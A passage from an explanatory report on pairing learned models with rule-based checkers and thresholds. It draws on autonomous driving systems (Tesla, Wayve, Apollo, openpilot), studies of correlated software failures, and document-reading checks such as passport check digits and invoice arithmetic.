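Their own assumptions imply a longer wait. Failures become rarer as the company fixes them, so once it has fixed half the situations, the fleet meets a new one only every other day. The share of situations the fleet has yet to meet after t days is e^(−t/1000), which falls to a tenth after about 2,300 days, or 6.3 years.

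A larger fleet would get there sooner. Elluswamy says that Tesla's cars produce 500 years of driving every day, which is about 4.4 million hours. The result depends even more on how many rare situations there are. Each row of this table starts from the same overall rate of one failure in a million hours:

| Rare situations behind the failures | Time to remove 90%, at 1 million hours a day | At 4.4 million hours a day |
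|---|---|---|
| 100, each once in 100 million hours | under 8 months | under 2 months |
| 1,000, each once in a billion hours | 6.3 years | 1.4 years |
| 10,000, each once in 10 billion hours | 63 years | 14 years |

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The last column is also too favorable to Tesla, because people do much of that driving themselves and so never have to correct the software. Tesla can partly compensate for this by comparing what its network predicted with what happened.

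End-to-end developers have good reason to doubt that a company must meet and fix each situation separately. If training on one skidding car teaches the network about skids in general, it fixes many situations at once. Tesla also creates new situations in a learned simulator, for example by making a car cut in where the real one kept to its lane. But retraining can make a network worse at something it used to do well. Elluswamy calls this a "whack-a-mole problem" and hopes to avoid it by training one sufficiently large model on all the cases at once.

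### Hand-written code moves into the training data

A company that removes rules from the car still has to decide what the network should imitate. Many people roll through stop signs, and a network trained on their driving would learn to do the same. Elon Musk has said that Tesla had to remove rolling stops from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that the hand-written code, and its bugs, have moved from the driving software into the software that selects the data. They add that bugs may be harder to find there, because engineers' established methods are for checking system code.

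A line of code that makes the car stop at a stop sign applies every time the car detects one, while removing rolling stops from the training data only makes a full stop more likely. Nobody can look up how much more likely.

Elluswamy's account of Tesla's methods supports the claim that hand-written rules have moved from the driving system into data selection and simulation. Tesla can't store everything its fleet records, so it selects clips using "explicit triggers", small neural networks that look for particular scenarios, and other techniques. Asked by an audience member about collision penalties in Tesla's simulator, Elluswamy said that a model could produce them or Tesla could use explicit collision checks. Wayve has worked with the University of Warwick on a framework for checking whether training and test data cover the conditions a car may meet. If a car will operate in London, for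 example, the framework checks that the data include snow, even if the car isn't designed to drive in it. Someone has to write the list of conditions, and it can be incomplete, as a rulebook can.

### Where Tesla and Wayve stand in late 2026

Most Teslas that drive themselves still need a person watching. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to its supervised software in the third quarter, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent report on the company's results. Tesla promises unsupervised driving in customers' cars next year, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026). Elluswamy says cars using the supervised software are twice as safe as manually driven ones over more than 10 billion miles, but that figure measures the network and an attentive driver together.

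Tesla's robotaxis are a better test. In June they were running without drivers in Austin, Houston and Dallas, and in July Elluswamy cited 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By the end of September the total was nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles). The two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, joined the Austin service that month and was involved in eight crashes in its first two months (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, while the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a test driver. Two million miles is far too little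 to judge the death rate, because people drive about 30 million miles per death on the human rate that Mobileye used.

Wayve is at an earlier stage. Wayve (2026) announced on 3 September that it had begun supervised rides with Uber in London. A licensed driver stays at the wheel, and the city's transport authority has approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*).

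Neither company has made clear which hand-written checks remain in its cars. Each Tesla has two chips that run copies of the same networks and cross-check each other. This protects the car if one chip fails, but two copies of a network will tend to make the same driving mistakes. Elluswamy's three talks don't describe a rule-based layer that can overrule the network. Remote operators do provide some backup. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critic's reading of federal crash reports, Motorhead (2026) counts five interventions by them.

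Kendall is sceptical of systems that combine a rule-based stack with a learned one, and says they often get "the worst of both worlds" or add cost and complexity. But he also says that Wayve can't simply add data and hope that hallucinations go away, and that the architecture has to be safe by design. Wayve's diagram of its system includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI could find no details of how it works. Wayve has also written about an Emergency Reflex that can draw on additional sensors and seems from its description to be at least partly learned. For carmakers, Wayve combines its driving software with separate active safety systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles*.

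## The case for caution: the risk moves to the connections between parts

When a carmaker installs Wayve's driving software beside a separate active safety system, someone has to decide which one controls the brakes and what the design of each can assume about the other. Those who urge caution expect much of a hybrid system's risk to lie in how its parts are connected.

### Accidents in which nothing broke

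Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known advocate of this view. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson explains that STPA, a hazard analysis method, looks for unsafe interactions between components as well as broken components, because an accident can happen when no component has failed. According to the trade magazine *Control*, Leveson thinks such accidents are becoming more common because systems are growing more complex and their parts more tightly linked, and software makes both problems worse.

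The US aviation regulator once warned that an aircraft's stall warning could come late if the stall began while the flaps were moving, even though every component worked as specified. The monitor on Flight 903 also worked as specified when it reset the pilots' displays.

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow named two conditions for accidents of this kind. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly changes others. Perrow concluded that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee, and that people should not build them where an accident would be catastrophic. He thought adding safety devices would not help, because each device adds complexity.

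Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that a safety device can cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But the three researchers find Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into sectors, strictly limited what passes between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a controller's mistake.

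They also rank protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe. This directly challenges the containment camp, since a checker is a protection system. The evidence for that ranking is weaker. The Fermi accident shows that a safety device can do harm, but not how often. Air traffic control itself uses collision alarms as well as careful divisions. The examples support keeping connections few and loose more strongly than they support leaving out checkers.

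By this reasoning, some hybrid systems are more exposed than others. A passport gate is loosely coupled because a traveller can wait for an officer if the software rejects their document. A car's checker has a fraction of a second to accept or replace a plan, and its decision immediately changes the situation the model must handle next.

### Learned models weaken the boundaries

Programmers usually limit unwanted interactions between modules with strict boundaries. Each module has a stated behaviour, and anyone can change its code as long as that behaviour stays the same. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* why this works badly for learned models. Developers use machine learning precisely where they can't specify the behaviour they want without referring to data, so they also can't specify exactly what the next module may rely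 on.

Sculley and colleagues at Google sum up the consequence as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If one input to a model shifts, retraining may change how the model weighs all its other inputs. A new training set or a changed setting can have the same effect.

Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature machine-learning system might end up with at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code ties the product to the quirks of one package and makes alternatives hard to try. Old branches in that code are also a hazard. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. A fallback branch also seldom runs, so it may carry a similar risk.

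A rule that corrects a model's error depends on that error staying the same. Suppose a model estimates distances 10% too short, and an engineer adds a rule that divides each estimate by 0.9. Later another team retrains the model and removes the error but leaves the rule in place. The car's software now calculates that an obstacle 45 metres away is 50 metres away, so the better model has made the product more dangerous. Sculley and colleagues describe chains in which each correction is itself a learned model, and warn of a deadlock in which improving any one part makes the whole worse. A hand-written correction creates the same dependence, although people can at least read it.

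Their account draws on years of work with live systems, such as spam filtering and advertising, but gives no counts of failures. It is good evidence that engineers know these problems well, but weak evidence of how often the problems injure anyone.

### Five kinds of interface fault

An interface can go wrong in at least five ways, and none of them requires a bug inside either part.

- Lost information. One component discards something that the next one needs. A speech recogniser finds "fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" almost equally likely but passes on only "fifteen", so the dose rule that follows has no reason to ask.
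- Mismatched units or formats. A model reports log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it is right, and a rule reads the number as a probability. The rule is meant to accept only results that are at least 90% likely, but a log-odds value of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 71%. Sculley and colleagues warn against passing such values around as bare numbers with no record of what they mean.
- Stale thresholds. Engineers tune a cut-off to one model and leave it in place when they replace the model.
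- Timing. A checker compares a car's planned path with obstacle positions that are 0.3 seconds old. At 20 m/s the car has moved 6 metres since then.
- Unclear authority. Cruise control requests acceleration while emergency braking requests a stop. If nobody has written down which request takes priority, the result may depend on which message arrives last.

### A cut-off that outlives its model

Stale thresholds are easy to miss because the product can seem to be improving. Suppose a learned model reads 100,000 forms, and a hand-written rule sends every result with a confidence below 0.90 to a clerk. The model misreads 1,000 forms and gives 5% of those misreadings a confidence of 0.90 or more, so 50 wrong results go through. The rule also sends the clerk 4% of the correct results.

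The company then retrains the model. The new one misreads only 800 forms, but it is also more confident. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1 that the result is right. Suppose that retraining raises all the odds to the power of 1.5, so that 9 to 1 becomes 27 to 1, or a confidence of 0.964. A result that would have scored 0.81 with the old model now scores 0.90 and passes. If 20% of misreadings and 99% of correct results now pass, the old rule accepts 160 wrong results.

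| Per 100,000 forms | Old model, cut-off 0.90 | New model, cut-off 0.90 | New model, cut-off 0.964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms the model misreads | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong results the rule accepts | 50 | 160 | 40 |
| Correct results sent to the clerk | 3,960 | 992 | 3,968 |
| All results sent to the clerk | 4,910 | 1,632 | 4,728 |

The model is more accurate and the clerk has two-thirds less work, but more than three times as many errors reach customers. In the risk formula, p has fallen from 0.01 to 0.008, while m, the share of errors that the checker misses, has risen from 0.05 to 0.2. Raising the cut-off to 0.964 makes the product better than it was before. These numbers are invented, and a retrained model could equally become less confident, which would give the clerk far too many false alarms to check. Sculley and colleagues suggest recalculating thresholds automatically on data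 set aside for this, because people who set many thresholds by hand will forget some.

### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Mobileye's leaders multiplied separate failure rates to argue that three parts would almost never fail together, and designers often justify a backup in the same way. For a model and its backup, the correct formula is

P(both fail) = P(model fails) × P(backup fails, given that the model has failed)

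The simple product is right only if the two fail independently, so that the second factor equals the backup's ordinary failure rate. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption on ordinary software. Some engineers had proposed having several people write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer.

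Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and decided from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had gone through several million tests.

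Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst got 99% of the tests right. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Some pairs were much worse than that. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times in a million tests, and version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs that version 8 failed on, whereas multiplying their failure rates predicts only 0.3 shared failures. Version 20 would therefore have been useless as a backup for version 8. Other pairs shared no failures, and nobody could have told from the failure rates alone which pairs would fail together.

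The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults occurred in at least two versions. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone.

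Hard inputs can produce this effect even if two components have nothing else in common. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each component independently fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each component then fails on one in 1,000 inputs, and both fail together on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the one in a million we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

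Retraining can have a similar effect on a checker. In this report's first example, a model made 100 harmful errors per million inputs, and its checker caught 90 of them. The obvious next step is to retrain the model on those 90 until it gets them right. If that works perfectly, the model makes only 10 errors per million, and the checker misses all of them. An engineer who still multiplies by the old miss rate of one in ten will predict one uncaught error per million instead of ten.

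Knight and Leveson state several limits of their experiment. They used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, written by students, most of whom had less than a year of experience outside their degree. They conclude only that multiple versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, not that they are useless. Two versions that fail on the same input may also give different wrong answers, in which case comparing them would still reveal a problem. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

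A learned model and a braking formula differ much more than two students' programs do, so they may share fewer mistakes, but there is no good basis for assuming how many fewer. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. N-version programming, the old idea of writing several versions of the same program, is coming back because language models have made extra versions easy to produce, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. If one language model writes all the versions, there is even less reason to expect independent mistakes.

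### Faults in open driving software

Companies rarely publish the code that connects their models, but the code for some driving systems is public. Apollo, from the Chinese company Baidu, is among the largest of these systems. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) examined version 5.0 in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* and found 28 learned models in a program of about 620,000 lines.

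Reading a traffic light shows how closely models and rules depend on each other in Apollo:

1. The software looks up on a detailed map where a light should be.
2. A learned model finds the light in the camera image.
3. Hand-written code discards impossible results, such as a box with a negative area, and uses the light's shape to choose one of three other models.
4. That model estimates the probability of each colour. If none reaches 0.5, the code records the colour as unknown.
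5. A hand-written tracker can replace an unknown colour with one from a moment earlier, using constraints such as that a yellow light does not turn green next.

Each step is sensible but relies on the ones before it. Peng and colleagues warn that an outdated map could be a single point of failure because so many other components use it.

Apollo also contains many cut-offs that can become outdated when a model changes. By default, the code requires a confidence of 0.95 to keep a lane marking, 0.4 to keep an obstacle in a camera image and 0.1 to keep a cluster of lidar points. Each cut-off is meaningful only for a particular model, yet a developer can switch between four camera models for obstacles by editing a configuration file. Peng and colleagues conclude that the surrounding code has to change along with the models to avoid bugs.

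Apollo's automatic tests ran only 21.5% of the lines and 13.3% of the branches, the alternative paths that code can take. Low coverage doesn't prove that the untested code is wrong, and the developers put extra effort into testing perception. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes version 9.0 as still modular, with learned detectors and a Kalman filter (a standard formula for combining noisy measurements) that can merge camera and lidar results.

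The driver-assistance software openpilot provides more direct evidence that a connection can cause a crash. In *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied the hand-written rule that combined camera and radar results in openpilot 0.8.5. If the camera model was no more than 50% confident that there was a vehicle ahead, the rule reported none, whatever the radar had measured, except at very low speed close to another vehicle.

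In one simulated drive, a cyclist cut in front of the car. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres when it was actually 2.9. The camera model's confidence was below the cut-off, so the rule discarded the radar's reading, and the car accelerated into the cyclist. In another drive, another car blocked the road after a collision, and the camera model's confidence that it was there was 49.9%. The simulated car drove into it although the radar reading was accurate.

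Zhong and colleagues searched for such crashes on two simulated roads, with this rule and with a more elaborate one that uses a Kalman filter. They re-ran each crash, changing only the rule, which they replaced with one that always picked the more accurate sensor. If the crash no longer happened, they attributed it to the rule. They found more than 150 crashes of this kind. In a later test, an improved rule that also tracked vehicles about to cut in avoided 137 of 182 crashes.

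Sensor data reached openpilot late when the computer was short of processing power, and this delay could also change whether the car crashed. Zhong and colleagues had to remove it before they could compare the rules fairly.

These results don't show how often such crashes would happen on real roads, because they come from a simulator search designed to find crashes, with no driver ready to brake. The problem also has no easy fix. If the car always gave priority to the closest radar reading, it might never overtake a slow vehicle in the next lane.

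*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers more bugs than earlier work, but in less depth. It classifies 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, another open driving system. Fixes to path planning, data flow and configuration were among the most common, and the study lists misuse of the interfaces between internal components as a separate cause. It probably undercounts interface faults because it includes only fixes that changed a single file, and a fault in the assumptions two components make about each other often requires changes to both.

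In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo, Autoware and two other open autopilots in situations where a safe course of action existed. All four showed major defects. The accidents happened mainly when the car switched from approaching a critical zone cautiously to trying to cross it, because the software overestimated what the car could do. The software also relied on unrealistic rates of acceleration and braking, a mismatch between the planner and the vehicle it controls.

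### Connections as places to test and log

Defenders of hybrid systems can reply that engineers are able to inspect the connections between parts. Zhong and colleagues could identify the cause of a crash because openpilot kept the camera's result, the radar's result and the rule separate. They could read the 49.9% and replace only the rule. A network that merges the two sensors by itself might have no such number to read or part to replace.

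The same is true of the stale threshold. A team that runs the same 100,000 forms through the old and the new model before release will see the clerk's share fall from 4.9% to 1.6% and can ask why. Sculley and colleagues, who warned most clearly about hidden connections, recommend a similar check on live systems, comparing the distribution of predictions with what actually happens. They also recommend simple rules around learned models, in the form of limits on a system's actions that are broad enough not to trigger needlessly and that alert a person when the system reaches them.

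Designers can also decide in advance what a system does when its components disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnects, and the crew has backup procedures for landing safely. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red when two programs disagree.

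An end-to-end system has some of the same risk, since it still has connections to its sensors, brakes and training data, and any retraining can change all of its behaviour at once. But being able to test the connections between separate components helps only if somebody does it, and Apollo's coverage figures suggest that this can't be taken for granted. Comparing two components also misses the inputs on which both are wrong in the same way, because it records only disagreements.

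## Reading documents: when can a fixed rule catch a misread?

The cautious camp's main objection is that a checker that shares the model's information also shares its errors. Document reading is a good place to test this because the checks are small enough to work through by hand. A fixed rule can catch a misread only if something else, on the page or elsewhere, contradicts it. Passports are designed to provide such contradictions: the two machine-readable lines at the foot of the photo page include digits whose only purpose is to reveal errors in other characters.

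### What one check digit catches

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the format of those lines. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* gives the example of 27 July 1952, which a passport shows as 520727. Multiplying the digits by the repeating weights 7, 3 and 1 gives 35, 6, 0, 49, 6 and 7. These add up to 103, and the last digit of that sum, 3, is the check digit.

If a model misreads one digit as another, the sum changes by the size of the mistake, which is between 1 and 9, times 7, 3 or 1. The check digit stays the same only if that change is a multiple of 10, which can't happen because none of the three weights shares a factor with 10. So the check catches every misread of a single digit as another digit.

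The check digit is weaker against swaps. When two neighbouring digits change places, the sum changes by the difference between the digits times the difference between their weights (4, 2 or 6). If the digits differ by 5, that change is a multiple of 10 and the check digit stays the same. For example, swapping the fourth and fifth digits of the date 520727 gives 520277, whose products add up to 83, so the check digit is still 3. A second rule catches this error because no month has 77 days, but a passport number has no such rule.

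Now suppose that a model misreads 1% of fields, or 10,000 in a million. If the misreads were completely random, one in ten would fit the printed check digit by luck. The software would reject 9,000 and accept 1,000, a silent-error rate of 0.1%. Real misreads aren't random, though, and the result depends heavily on what kind they are. The mix in this table is invented:

| Kind of misread in a passport number | Misreads per million fields | Misreads that pass the check |
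|---|---|---|
| One digit read as another digit | 8,000 | 0 |
| Several characters wrong | 1,500 | about 150 |
| A 6 read as a G, or a similar pair | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 650 |

The silent-error rate is now 0.065%, and most of it comes from the rarest kind of misread, in which a digit is read as a letter. Letters count as 10 for A up to 35 for Z, but only the last digit of the sum matters, so a G, which counts as 16, has the same effect as a 6. In the same way, an S can replace an 8, an L a 1 and a U a 0. If a country uses only digits in its passport numbers, a rule that forbids letters in that field catches all 500 of these misreads.

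Models do confuse these pairs. Berghaus, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing*, tested eight models that read images directly and found that they did much worse on international bank account numbers (IBANs) than on other invoice fields. A common mistake was to read a zero as an O or a U. The passport formula would catch the O, which counts as 24, but miss the U, which counts as 30. IBANs have a stronger check, based on the remainder after division by 97, which a random error passes only about once in 97 times. Check digits help most with long strings that have no meaning, because a model that relies on context finds them hard to read.

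The last digit of a passport's lower line is a check digit that covers the number, the dates and some optional data together. It doesn't help catch errors in the number. The number comes first in the calculation, so its characters get the same weights as in the number's own check digit, and an error that passes that check passes this one too. The dates get different weights the second time, so the last digit can catch some date errors that the dates' own check digits miss.

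No check digit covers the holder's name. Border systems can compare it with the name printed higher on the page, but the two spellings may legitimately differ. For example, ICAO lets countries write Ü as UE, UXX or U in the machine-readable lines. A strict comparison would therefore reject some travellers whose passports the model had read correctly.

### When the model has already used the rule

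Designers can also apply a rule while the model is reading. *Improving Structured Text Recognition with Regular Expression Biasing* (2021) tested a recogniser that favoured readings matching the passport format, which fixes the length of each line and the characters allowed at each position. This bias reduced character errors by 36% and prevented many confusions between 0 and O. At the strongest bias setting, the reduction fell to 20% because the search discarded some good readings too early.

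This is a sensible use of the rule, but a format check afterwards can't catch the remaining errors, because every output already fits the format.

The same happens to a check digit if the software keeps trying until one reading passes. Suppose that the model's second choice is correct for 8,100 of the 9,000 random misreads that the check digit caught, and that for each of the other 900 the software tries ten more readings, all wrong. Each reading has a one in ten chance of fitting the check digit, so the chance that at least one of the ten fits is 65%. The software therefore accepts about 590 more wrong numbers, which raises the silent errors from 1,000 to about 1,590, but people have to deal with only about 310 rejected passports instead of 9,000. That may be acceptable at a hotel reception but not at a border. To calculate the silent-error rate, a product's designers need to know how many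 attempts the software makes as well as the check-digit formula.

A model that generates text could also weaken the check if it reads both the field and the check digit. If it has learned the check-digit formula from many examples, it might output a digit that fits its own misreading of the field. It is unclear whether this happens in practice. A designer can rule it out by using a separate, simpler reader for the check digit.

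### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Many documents have no check digit. Bank cheques are an early example of how designers dealt with this. In June 1996, several American banks began using a cheque reader built around a neural network, which eventually read millions of cheques a day. The software found the places where the amount might be, cut them into possible characters and had the network score each one. It kept only the strings that formed a valid amount and chose the most probable. If that reading wasn't probable enough compared with the alternatives, the software rejected the cheque and left it for a person to read.

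On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The previous system had also misread 1%, but it read only 68% correctly and rejected 31%. The bank's risk was therefore the same with either system, but the new one left clerks with little more than half as many cheques to handle. The developers credited the improvement to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar of valid amounts, and a design that made hand-designed parts easy to adjust. Training the parts jointly made only a minor difference, though they had trained only a small subset of the parameters jointly.

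This kind of rejection works well, but it relies on the network's own scores, so it isn't an independent check. The 1% of cheques the software got wrong were those the network misread with high confidence. The payer also writes the amount in words, which could provide an independent check, but this system read only the figures, for simplicity and speed.

Designers might ask a language model to decide which documents need a person. *Beyond Blind Compliance* (Zhou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks that nobody could complete properly, for example because a vital number was blurred or the question contradicted the page. Without a warning, GPT-5 noticed the problem in 15% of them, and the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, in 50%. PaddleOCR-VL, a specialised document-reading model, noticed it in fewer than 1%.

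When Zhou and colleagues told the models to check first whether the task was possible, GPT-5's share rose to 84%. Many models also refused more of the 200 sound control tasks, so the instruction reduced misses but increased false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but the results vary so much with the wording of the instruction that a product needs another trigger for human review, such as a fixed rule or a measured confidence threshold.

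### Models that rewrite what they read

Older text-recognition programs such as Tesseract, which is open-source and widely used, work roughly character by character. A vision-language model generates text from the image, using its knowledge of language as well as the marks on the page. In the Amazon study *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Mohta and colleagues measured how often such models change the text. They deliberately altered some of the longer words in 1,706 documents and asked seven models for exact transcriptions. In one version they replaced letters with similar-looking ones, so that "standard" became "stsnbard". In others they shuffled the inner letters or used random ones.

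Each model's score is its F1, which combines the share of its output words that are right with the share of the page's words that it found. The damage lowered Tesseract's score by about 1% or less. Specialised document models mostly lost 0.2 to 8 points, and a small general model lost up to 14.

The larger general model, Qwen3-VL-235B, read undamaged scientific papers better than Tesseract, scoring 92.6 points against 89.0. When some words had letters replaced with similar-looking ones, its score fell to 80.2, while Tesseract's stayed at 88.8. About 12% of the words were damaged this way, so the 12-point loss suggests that the model misread most of them. In 80% of its errors on damaged words, it gave the original word instead of the altered one on the page.

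Turning every doubtful string into a real word is helpful if the damage is a typing error and harmful if the reader needs to know exactly what the page contains. It also undermines fixed rules such as spelling checks, which catch many of Tesseract's mistakes because they look like mistakes but can't catch a misread that is itself a real word. Lee and colleagues used English text and artificial damage, so their figures show that models do this but not how often it matters in an office.

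The same habit appears with real documents. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 readers on 175 microfilm images from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship. On the median page, the character error rate (CER), roughly the share of characters a reader gets wrong, was 1.7% for the best vision-language model, 5.7% for the best traditional reader and 11.9% for Tesseract. Averaged over all pages, the best model's rate was 11.2%, against 10.2% for the best traditional reader, because the model sometimes skipped large parts of a page or got stuck repeating itself.

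Some errors barely affected those rates but changed the facts. Models added names to lists of people. They also replaced one person or country with another, mostly where the image was perfectly legible. The archive is evidence in human rights investigations, so an invented name is far worse than a garbled one. When a model accepted free instructions, Gardella and colleagues told it not to invent missing text and to mark unreadable passages as illegible, but many models still filled such passages with plausible words.

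A format rule can't catch an invented name, because the name looks like any other, but a second reader might. Different models invented different words for the same unreadable passage, so comparing two of them would have exposed the invention. Gardella and colleagues also saw hints that traditional readers and vision-language models fail in different places. They suggest combining the two, though they say this needs more experiments.

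Combining them could require a lot of manual checking on pages this bad. If errors were evenly spread and independent, the best model would correctly read a whole eight-character number on a typical page of the archive 87% of the time, and the best traditional reader 62%. Both would be right only 54% of the time, so a person would have to check nearly half the numbers. Real errors cluster in the worst parts of a page, so fewer numbers would need checking. On a clean modern form, where both readers rarely err, the comparison would leave very little to check.

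Berghaus and colleagues also tried having a traditional reader convert each page to text and giving the language model only the text. On scanned receipts, the best result fell from 87% of fields correct to 47%. On clean invoices, most models scored 84% or 85% regardless of their ability, which suggests that the conversion was limiting their accuracy. These results support the end-to-end camp's complaint about hand-built interfaces. Comparing the model's output with the traditional reader's avoids that loss, because the model still sees the image and the traditional reader is used only to check the result.

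### Adding up an invoice

Invoices and receipts contain their own check, since the items should add up to the subtotal, and the subtotal plus tax should equal the total. Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, built three layers of checks around language models that extract up to 53 fields from such documents:

1. The output must have the right format, with the expected field names.
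2. Every extracted value must appear, character for character, in the text that a separate reader found on the page.
3. The amounts must fit together arithmetically, within a tolerance of 0.5%.

The second layer catches invented values, but it also rejects a correct value if the separate reader got it wrong.

They tried the checks on a small language model that they had trained for the task. On CORD, a public collection of receipts, the share of receipts with every field correct was 74% before the checks and 83.5% among those that passed. Out of 100 receipts, the checks divided them like this:

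| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Every field correct | 71 | 3 |
| At least one field wrong | 14 | 12 |

Twelve of the 15 alarms were real, so by the accounting formula the checks lower the total harm as long as sending a receipt to a person does less than 80% of the harm of accepting a wrong one, which is an easy condition to meet. But the checks missed 14 of the 26 faulty receipts. On SROIE, a harder collection, they raised the F1 score from 81 to 91 but accepted only 46% of receipts, and about three-quarters of the accepted receipts still had at least one wrong field.

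Arithmetic checks miss some errors. They don't cover item names. The tolerance, which allows for rounding, lets small misreads through: if the items add up to 12,450 and the model reads the total as 12,480, the difference is only 0.24%. An equation also counts only if all its values are present, so a model that extracts fewer fields is tested less. Hemmer and colleagues fill in missing values by calculation, and this is where the check most clearly lacks independent information. If a model extracts the items but leaves out the total, the software calculates the total from the items, so the two always agree.

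Countries use commas and full stops differently in numbers, so "1.250" can mean one and a quarter or one thousand two hundred and fifty. If the software misreads one amount on an invoice, the sums fail and a check of the arithmetic catches the error. If it misreads every amount in the same way, they can all be a thousand times too small and the invoice still adds up, because 1.250 plus 2.500 equals 3.750 under either reading. Catching that error would require a rule that uses information from outside the invoice, such as a comparison with the purchase order.

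The rules also reject correct readings. Even hand-corrected labels broke the arithmetic rules in 3.5% of the CORD documents and 4.5% of the SROIE documents. The most common reason was confusion between commas and full stops. Others were discounts that the rules didn't account for, figures cut off at the edge of the image, and a few receipts on which the shop got the sum wrong. The rules would still reject about 3.5% of the CORD receipts if a model read every one perfectly.

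Hemmer and colleagues also had another model, Pixtral, produce 16 answers per receipt instead of one, and kept an answer that passed the rules. The share of CORD receipts with an accepted answer rose from 44% to 83%, while the F1 score of the accepted answers fell from 74.0 to 71.5. On SROIE, the accepted share rose from 20% to 51% and the score fell from 45.4 to 41.9. The drop is smaller than in the invented passport example, but in both collections the extra attempts got more answers past the rules without making the accepted ones more accurate.

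Some companies also use rules to do the arithmetic. *LAVA*, by Shu, Wang and colleagues, describes a system from the Canadian bank BMO for checking documents such as mortgage applications. When a check involves a calculation, a language model writes the formula and an ordinary program evaluates it, because language models make mistakes with numbers. The program would evaluate a wrong formula too, so the bank has a second language model compare the formula with the business rule. The arithmetic is exact, but the choice of what to calculate still depends on learned components.

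### The scanners that changed the numbers

Hand-engineered parts can also fail silently. In July 2013 a user of a Xerox office scanner noticed that a scanned construction plan labelled one room as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. The user's account, *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, includes a cost table in which a 65 had become an 85. The scanner had altered the image itself with text recognition switched off, so no model had misread the numbers.

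The cause was how the scanner compressed its files. It cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, stored one patch from each group and used it in place of the others. When the software wrongly put a 6 in a group of 8s, it replaced the 6 with a sharp 8. The file format, JBIG2, also allows a lossless method that corrects such mistakes by storing the differences between patches, but the scanners left that step out.

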